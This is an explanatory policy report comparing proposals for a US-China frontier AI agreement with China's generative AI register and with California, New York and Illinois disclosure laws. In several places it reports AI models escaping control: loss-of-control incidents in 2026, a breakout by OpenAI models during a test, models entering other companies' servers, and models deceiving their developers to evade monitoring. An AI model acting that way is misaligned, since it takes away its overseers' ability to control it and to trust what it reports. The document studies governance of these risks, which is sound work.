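# Proposals for a US-China Agreement on Frontier AI: Model Registration, Safeguards and One-Sided Regulation

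## The proposal and the terms it uses

Proposals for a US-China agreement on frontier AI concern the most capable current AI models and the two countries that do the most to develop them. The fullest version has four parts. Developers would register these models with their own government. They would disclose each model's safeguards, meaning any measures that keep it from causing serious harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who can use it, monitoring what it does and protecting its files from theft. They would also disclose a breakout plan, a written account of how they would detect, stop, trace and report an event in which the model acted outside its limits. The United States and China would introduce these duties together, so that neither country's companies are bound by them while the other's are not.

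No such agreement exists. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The four demands come from different authors, most of whom argue for only one or two of them.

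### Where the demands come from

The oldest of these proposals is the call for a register. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to tell them. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and technology, Tino Cuéllar then headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. They wanted each government to keep a register of models above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above GPT-4. Developers would have a legal duty to describe, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered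 model or to use its services, so customers would have their own reason to ask for proof of registration. The penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosures would be at least removal from the register.

Much of the case for the 2023 proposal was that honest companies would register, so a government would know to scrutinize those that did not. This works only if the government can detect an undeclared large model, which is easier when the model is sold to the public than when a company keeps it for its own use. The proposal was also purely national and did not ask rival governments to agree on anything. It did not require companies to report their safeguards or their plans for a loss of control.

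Other proposals call for companies to disclose their safeguards, but differ over who should see the information. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion, favours making most of it public, including the principles that companies train their models to follow, and reserving only some particularly sensitive information for the US government. Current law requires very little of this disclosure. Hadfield and colleagues preferred confidential filing because it protects trade secrets. The choice matters for any arrangement with China because Beijing can read whatever American companies publish, with or without an agreement, but would learn the contents of a confidential filing in Washington only if Washington shared them.

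In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes well beyond disclosure. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards.

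Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, comes closest to supporting the breakout plan. Citing the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months, it calls for stronger readiness for when safeguards fail and for countries to prepare together for severe incidents that cross borders. However, its main regulatory demand is mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which is different from the breakout plan and stricter.

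Much of the support for involving other countries comes from the people who build the models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but it does not specify how to do this, according to the Center for American Progress. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". In the same essay, he urged Washington to slow China's progress and keep restricting its purchases of advanced chips, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also accepts the need for international cooperation but is mainly about domestic law. The Institute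 for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) dates the blueprint to 2 June and describes its plan to turn existing state laws into a federal one and strengthen the government's own testing centre.

### Registration and licensing

Registration, strictly, is a duty to tell a government that a model exists and to give it specified information about the model. Licensing is a duty to get permission before training or releasing the model. Hadfield and colleagues proposed a register that need not carry any further requirements, and they treated licensing as something policymakers might add later for particular uses, such as models that help manage the power grid.

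Even so, their design makes the distinction a little less clear. If nobody may lawfully use an unregistered model, and the government can remove a model from the register, then whoever keeps the register can make a model unlawful to use. How far that power goes depends on whether the registrar must accept every complete filing or may reject one, which the 2023 proposal left open.

Practice in both countries has further blurred the line between registration and licensing. China requires models to be registered and tested, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, and Compliance Week treats the Chinese filing system, in operation since 2023, as a step that a model must pass before release. The American framework of 2026 is formally voluntary. Companies may submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).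 Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system whose coverage is uncertain because the administration has not released the text. The US government can also stop a model without any licensing law. In June 2026, government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The two governments could therefore sign an agreement on "registration" and mean different things by the word, unless the agreement states what a registrar may refuse.

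### Which models the duties would cover

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the term a narrower meaning that has influenced policy since. It used the term for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose dangerous capabilities could be enough to threaten public safety and global security. The paper's examples of such capabilities include designing new biochemical weapons and evading human control. This definition is hard to use as a legal test because it depends on what a model could do, which nobody knows until someone has tested it, and perhaps not even then.

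Lawmakers therefore tend to use a stand-in that they can count, usually the developer's revenue or the model's training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those N counts only the ones in use.)

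This measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate indicator of danger over time. The GPT-4 threshold of 2023 has a similar problem, because it would now cover many models far from the frontier. A compute threshold might also affect the two countries unevenly. American restrictions keep the best chips from Chinese developers, which gives them a strong incentive to use computing power more efficiently. A strong Chinese model could therefore fall below a threshold that an equally capable American model crosses.

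Open-weight models raise a separate difficulty because anyone can download the trained parameters and then run or alter the model, and no one can recall it. A government can register such a model easily, but the disclosure of safeguards is less useful because it describes the version the developer released and reveals little about copies that other people have changed. Hall finds in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models limits any safeguard that depends on the developer's control. A breakout plan that relies on switching the model off would fail for the same reason, since the developer can stop only its own servers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports Chinese developers' response that openness has a defensive value, since security teams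 can inspect and modify the models for their own work.

### Breakout and sudden defection

In the AI debate, a breakout is an event in which a model acts outside its limits, for instance by entering computer systems it has no permission to use. Arms controllers have long used the same word for a country quickly abandoning weapons limits it has accepted, before the other side can respond. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb; building a usable weapon takes longer. "Sudden defection" is a clearer term for a country abandoning its limits, and using it reserves "breakout" for AI models.

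An agreement on frontier AI would have to deal with two dangers. One is the danger from a model, which breakout plans address. The other is that one government signs, waits and then races ahead, which the agreement would have to address through its form and through verification, the means by which each party checks on the other.

The usual choice of form is between a treaty and a memorandum of understanding. A treaty binds states in international law, and in the United States the president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify one. A memorandum, as the term is used here, records commitments in writing without that legal force, although governments have sometimes signed "memoranda" that they intended to be binding. Trump and Xi could conclude a non-binding memorandum quickly and revise it as the technology changes, but either could also drop it without breaking international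 law. It would place no duty on companies, so each government would need its own rules and an office with the authority to apply them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has such an office: no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and in Beijing many ministries and agencies have a stake but none has clear authority to judge frontier risks.

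### Why the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the frontier. In spring 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the combined performance of the large AI computing clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. At the start of 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Both figures are ageing, and the count of clusters was far from complete, so they are only rough estimates. A lead of months is large enough for Americans to want to protect, but a pause by the United States alone could erase it.

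ABC News reports that American companies pursue the frontier with the best chips and mostly keep their models closed, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper, open models. Some American companies use Chinese models, so a rule that covers only closed American products would miss some of the models Americans use. Axios reports that the 2026 framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted once they are released.

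### The main positions

Some proposals call for a binding agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft text for one that could hold back the most powerful systems for decades, and acknowledges that it would give up the American lead and that verification might leak secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) follows the example of nuclear diplomacy and starts with a register of advanced chips rather than models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposes a smaller bargain, with some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes his idea but argues for a dialogue on reducing risk.

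Others would settle for communication in a crisis. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get used to talking before the first emergency. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" and that the leaders need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

A third camp believes that restraint helps the rival. Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, but *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that the United States can sensibly regulate alone. There is suspicion in China too, where the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* responds to the American suspicion by arguing that unmitigated confrontation would endanger everyone, including both rivals.

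Finally, some oppose such controls even at home. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected when the White House was considering a government review of models before release. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a step towards self-regulation. The institute objects to government sign-off, which is licensing. It would have less to object to in a simple duty to register models, provided no further requirements were added.

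## China's register of AI models

China has required developers to register public generative AI services since 2023, so an agreement on registration could build on an existing system there. But the register grew out of the country's rules on online content. It sorts products by their influence on the public, whereas the proposals for frontier AI would sort models by capability. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the register, which held 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026).

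### Who has to file

The main rule for companies launching a chatbot to the public in China is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures require a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That generally includes every chatbot and image generator open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an account by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators sometimes apply these requirements to products meant only for businesses.

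Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the company must file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The algorithm filing dates from 2022, when regulators wanted to know how apps chose which videos or posts to show people. Companies had ten working days after launch to complete it, and it remains largely a formality. The generative AI filing is much harder and comes before launch.

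A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app with the local CAC office. National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, requires the underlying model to have its own filing already (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). Most of the work therefore falls on the companies that develop or substantially adapt models.

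### From application to listing

The Hangzhou company submits five documents with its application: a report on its safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the workers who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. The 2024 requirements let the company do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The assessor marks every provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable".

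The company then sets up accounts so that the provincial office can test the model before its public release, although some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hands this work to outside agencies. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts it and tries again. No company formally fails, but these rounds of testing can continue for a long time. Bit Wise based its account on interviews from April to June 2024 with lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers disagreed on some points, including whether provincial offices run tests or only forward the papers to Beijing, but they agreed that the procedure kept changing.

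Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that some companies waited several months for an answer early on. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average wait there to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then 216 models had completed the process in Beijing, more than anywhere else in the country.

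Once the CAC accepts a filing, it adds the service to a public list. The company must show users the model's name and filing number, somewhere prominent in the product or on its details page. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants gave up or are still adjusting their models.

The register held 302 services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Cyberspace Administration registration of generative AI services*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It grew by another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Local offices had also registered 955 apps that run on filed models. These figures count services of every kind and do not show how many run on frontier models. The newest entries include three services that run on a mobile phone.

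Scholars disagree on whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies now merely register their assessments with local offices and need no licence. Sheehan has argued that regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since officials can keep a public product offline until they are satisfied. Chinese regulators can therefore already reject a complete filing, a power that Hadfield and colleagues left unsettled in their 2023 proposal.

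### What the model has to pass

The current test comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

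The company must build a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week. It must also build three banks of test questions and update them every month.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
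| Answers to risky questions | Bank of 2,000; samples of 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500; sample of 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500; sample of 300 | At most 5% refused |

A separate rule bars a company from training on any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy".

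The last two rows of the table set opposing requirements on refusals. A cautious developer could easily pass the first refusal test by training its model to avoid politics altogether. But the model may decline no more than one in twenty of the questions it should answer, and these include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

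The main question bank gives most weight to the 17 risks involving political content and discrimination. It must hold at least 50 questions on each of these and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks, so the 17 account for 850 of the 1,130 questions assigned to specific risks. The company can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 questions as it likes.

The 90% pass mark is also an average across all the risks. A risk with 50 questions makes up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still score 97.5%. Officials might notice when they test the model themselves, but the written standard would allow it. An average may be tolerable for offensive remarks, where the harm depends roughly on how often they occur, but it would be a poor test for help with a biological weapon, where one good answer might be enough.

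National Technical Committee 260's 2024 requirements, known as TC260-003, were China's main testing document until the 2025 standard succeeded them. They set the same minimum sizes for the keyword library and question banks, but they also had a clause on dangers that the new standard does not mention. The clause told companies to watch the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about systems able to deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves, and to focus on the danger that people would use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It included no test questions or pass mark.

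### What the register leaves out

Compared with the four-part proposal for frontier AI, the register's largest omission is internal use. The rules apply to services offered to the public. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that officials drafting the rules in 2023 considered making all training data comply with the state's information controls, but the final version covered only output that the general public could see. A company can therefore train a frontier model and use it for its own research without filing for it. In May 2024, the news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Some of the rest were presumably waiting, and 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to offer them to the public.

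The standard barely covers dangerous capabilities. The list of 31 risks includes "endangering national security" and other illegal content, and instructions for making a weapon might well count as either. But the standard judges a model by its answers to test questions. It does not require the company to find out what the model could do for a skilled user who got past its refusals, or what it could do with access to other computers.

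The standard also has no breakout plan. The closest provisions require companies to monitor user inputs for attacks on the model, inspect the model for hidden backdoors and prepare "emergency management measures". These mostly concern outsiders who try to manipulate the model, but a breakout can happen without an outside attacker. The standard's recovery provisions aim at "business continuity", which means keeping the service running, whereas in a breakout the developer would need to shut it down. Scott Singer, another Carnegie researcher, told the Times that California, by contrast, requires companies to plan for a system that escapes human control.

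A lack of enforcement does not explain any of this. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had led to action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). Even three months later, the register held only about 2,200 services and apps, so many of those products were probably not on it. The CAC can evidently police content across a very large market, but judging whether a model could help to design a pathogen takes different expertise.

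### Moves towards frontier risk

Chinese companies have promised more than the register requires. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed the AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the pledges that mostly Western developers made in Seoul that May, when Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. In both texts, companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Some of the wording is identical. However, the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which are levels of risk a company will not cross, and on the steps it will take if it reaches one. The Chinese text puts much less weight on red lines and has more on data security and open-source releases. Singer suggests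 that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show its support for the industry.

The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but they may matter more than such pledges usually do. The industry alliance that led the effort works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It also drew up recommendations and a pledge in 2019 and 2020, to which Singer traces China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

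The government's statements on frontier risk have so far been guidance. Technical Committee 260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it does not require companies to file anything. A new Article 20 in China's amended Cybersecurity Law directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and safety supervision, though Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties.

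A general AI law could go further than the present register. The state planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed one up, according to Merits & Tree's bulletin. It made a similar promise on 3 November and added that China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. If those standards include training and internal testing, they would apply to stages that the present register does not cover. It is not yet clear whether they will also address dangerous capabilities.

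A much starker official warning appeared later that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that the essay may express only the journal's view and does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

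The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Still, the editors seem to have meant it, since eleven days later they repeated it word for word in Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a shorter piece for the journal's website.

The original essay also makes the more practical complaint that countries have no common standard for reporting software vulnerabilities. It says that in 2026, flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and incompatible rules delayed the response. This is an argument for shared incident reporting, though the essay also accuses "certain countries" of destroying trust through export controls and exclusive clubs.

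An earlier commentary on the Qiushi website, *Who Takes the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), came closer to the idea of a breakout plan. It was a response in July to a breakout by OpenAI models during a test. Zhong Yan calls for leading companies to fit their models with guardrails, and for every AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to have clear limits on what it may decide and do, and a way to trace its actions afterwards. Zhong Yan also calls for countries to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The commentary presents the incident as proof that the American approach neglects safety, but does not mention that China's own standard has no such requirements for agents.

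China's newest controls, proposed on 16 October 2026, would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

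This creates a second Chinese register, in which the duty applies to a technology whether or not it affects public opinion. In that respect it is more like a frontier register than the CAC's list is. But it records only technology that leaves the country, and it exempts published technology, which matters a great deal in China because several leading developers release their models' weights.

### What filing has cost Chinese developers

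China is often cited as evidence that a country can regulate AI and still compete. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that China built the world's most extensive AI rules in a way that "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". When the 2023 rules took effect, China's best models were far behind the American ones and seemed likely to fall further back, but the gap narrowed. According to Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis. The register's growth also suggests that the filing requirement has not kept new products off the market.

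There were costs, however. Besides the companies that waited months, some looked at the requirements and left generative AI for industrial applications, as Sheehan acknowledges in the June article. Those companies appear in neither the register nor the rankings, so the visible successes give too favourable a picture. When Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors of a substantial burden from half a dozen or more AI regulations, and said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant. (A prospectus has to list risks, so this shows that the burden is real but not how large it is.)

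The burden on companies would have been heavier if the government had not relaxed its draft rules. The 2023 draft's requirement that all training data satisfy the censors would have set companies back by months, because the models they learned from had been trained on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The Star quotes a lawyer who has represented Alibaba as saying that some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft rules. Sheehan also credits the regulators' method of issuing narrow rules quickly, leaving the details to technical standards and learning from frequent meetings with companies.

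None of this shows how Chinese AI would have developed without the rules, and developers might have moved even faster. Sheehan does not claim that regulation helped China catch up, and attributes most of the outcome to talent, capital and computing power. A two-month wait is not trivial compared with the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI estimated. But it delays only the public launch in China. The company can train its next model in the meantime, and Bit Wise thinks some companies may launch abroad first.

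For the frontier proposals, China's experience is good evidence that a country can make developers file documents and pass a test before a public launch without crippling them. It is much weaker evidence about the burden of rules for training or internal use, or of a test for dangerous capabilities that might delay a model for longer, because China has not imposed them.

### The censorship objection

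Others object to the system's purpose, regardless of its cost, and call it an instrument of censorship. The evidence for this is strong, and Sheehan accepts much of it. Sheehan writes that the 2023 regulation's primary goal was to keep public models from producing content that breaks China's information controls. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* likewise finds that the rules particularly targeted the safety of information content. Zhipu told investors that the rules made it a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be central to the official tests.

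The standard used for censorship also protects personal data and requires companies to let users keep their conversations out of training. Regulators have since extended their methods to the labelling of AI-generated content and to companion chatbots, and are developing safeguards for agents. Officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but have since spent years testing models and meeting their developers. If Beijing decided to test for dangerous capabilities before release, companies would already be legally required to file, and regulators would already have test accounts and the power to make a company wait. Beijing would still need new tests, new experts and rules that also cover AI not offered to the public.

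Sheehan concludes that the United States should learn from China's system without copying it, since many parts of it contradict American values on free speech and on the state's power over private companies. If the United States sought an agreement on stricter registration without naming the risks it had in mind, China could comply by tightening its controls on political speech.

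## What American law makes developers disclose

The United States has no counterpart to the CAC's register. The federal government required developers to report their largest training runs from October 2023 to January 2025, but since then only the states have imposed binding duties. California's law is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government has relied on voluntary reviews and promises, and once used export controls to restrict two models.

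### The 2023 order

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry, to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

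This was close to registration in the strict sense, and it covered models still in training, which no American law now requires developers to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never written the duty into law, so Trump could end it on his own. A president could just as easily undo an American promise to China that rested on an executive order.

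### Three state laws on one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its full text, in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would only just exceed this threshold.

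Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

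Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. China's register does not cover internal use.

A smaller frontier developer has much less to do. It must publish a short report on each model, with facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under it.

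New York's law began as a different bill, but the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, copies most of California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds and requires the framework to cover the same ten subjects. It is slightly stricter because a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe only how the company "approaches" it.

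Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other states. The audits begin in 2028, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins. The statute also has rules on publishing the audit results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*.

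| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Limit if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
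| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Filing by the developer | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement |

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. The laws probably rely more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit than on the fines.

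None of the three depends on a developer's nationality. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A Chinese company as large as Alibaba could therefore have to file in New York if one of its models crossed the compute threshold and ran there. But the state would have few ways to check how much computing power a company had used in Hangzhou.

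### What counts as a reportable incident

The definition of an incident, which California and New York share word for word, matters more than the time limits. The definition depends on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

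A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

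Suppose that during a security test a model enters another company's servers and copies some files. This is clearly a breakout, and close to what happened in several of the 2026 incidents, but the developer might not have to report it. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the model may not have deceived its developer. A cautious lawyer might still advise reporting it, because the law is unclear on whether a small harm can count as a catastrophic risk coming about. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the model had hidden its actions from the developer's monitors, since a hacking test is not designed to provoke that kind of deception.

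The reporting rules have a similar gap for theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of America's best model, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. California's lawmakers evidently could have written a broader rule, because the whistleblower section of SB 53 also counts thefts of weights that result in damage to or loss of property.

New York's 72-hour limit starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, while California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Fifteen days would be far too long for a breakout that is still spreading, and the 24-hour rule applies only if the developer sees an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

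### How close the states come to registration and breakout plans

New York's register of developers is the nearest American law comes to registration, and California has no register. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed and can charge $1,000 for each day a filing is missing or false. Developers also share the cost of running the new office. The Paypers reported in November that the state had already opened registration.

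The listed contents of the statement do not include model names. Yet a developer has to renew its statement when "the frontier model" changes owners, even if the statement never named that model. The same section requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", which might let officials ask for a list of models without a new law. Nothing in the section lets officials refuse a complete filing, so this is registration rather than the licensing that Chinese regulators practice. Starting in January, Illinois will also require a disclosure statement, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

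All three states require part of a breakout plan. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. But the response plan has to cover only incidents that meet the narrow definition above. The company decides what the plan contains, and the law does not require it to say how it would shut a model down, trace what the model had done or warn the owners of the systems it had entered. Once the company has published its framework, it can be fined for breaking it.

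### The voluntary federal review

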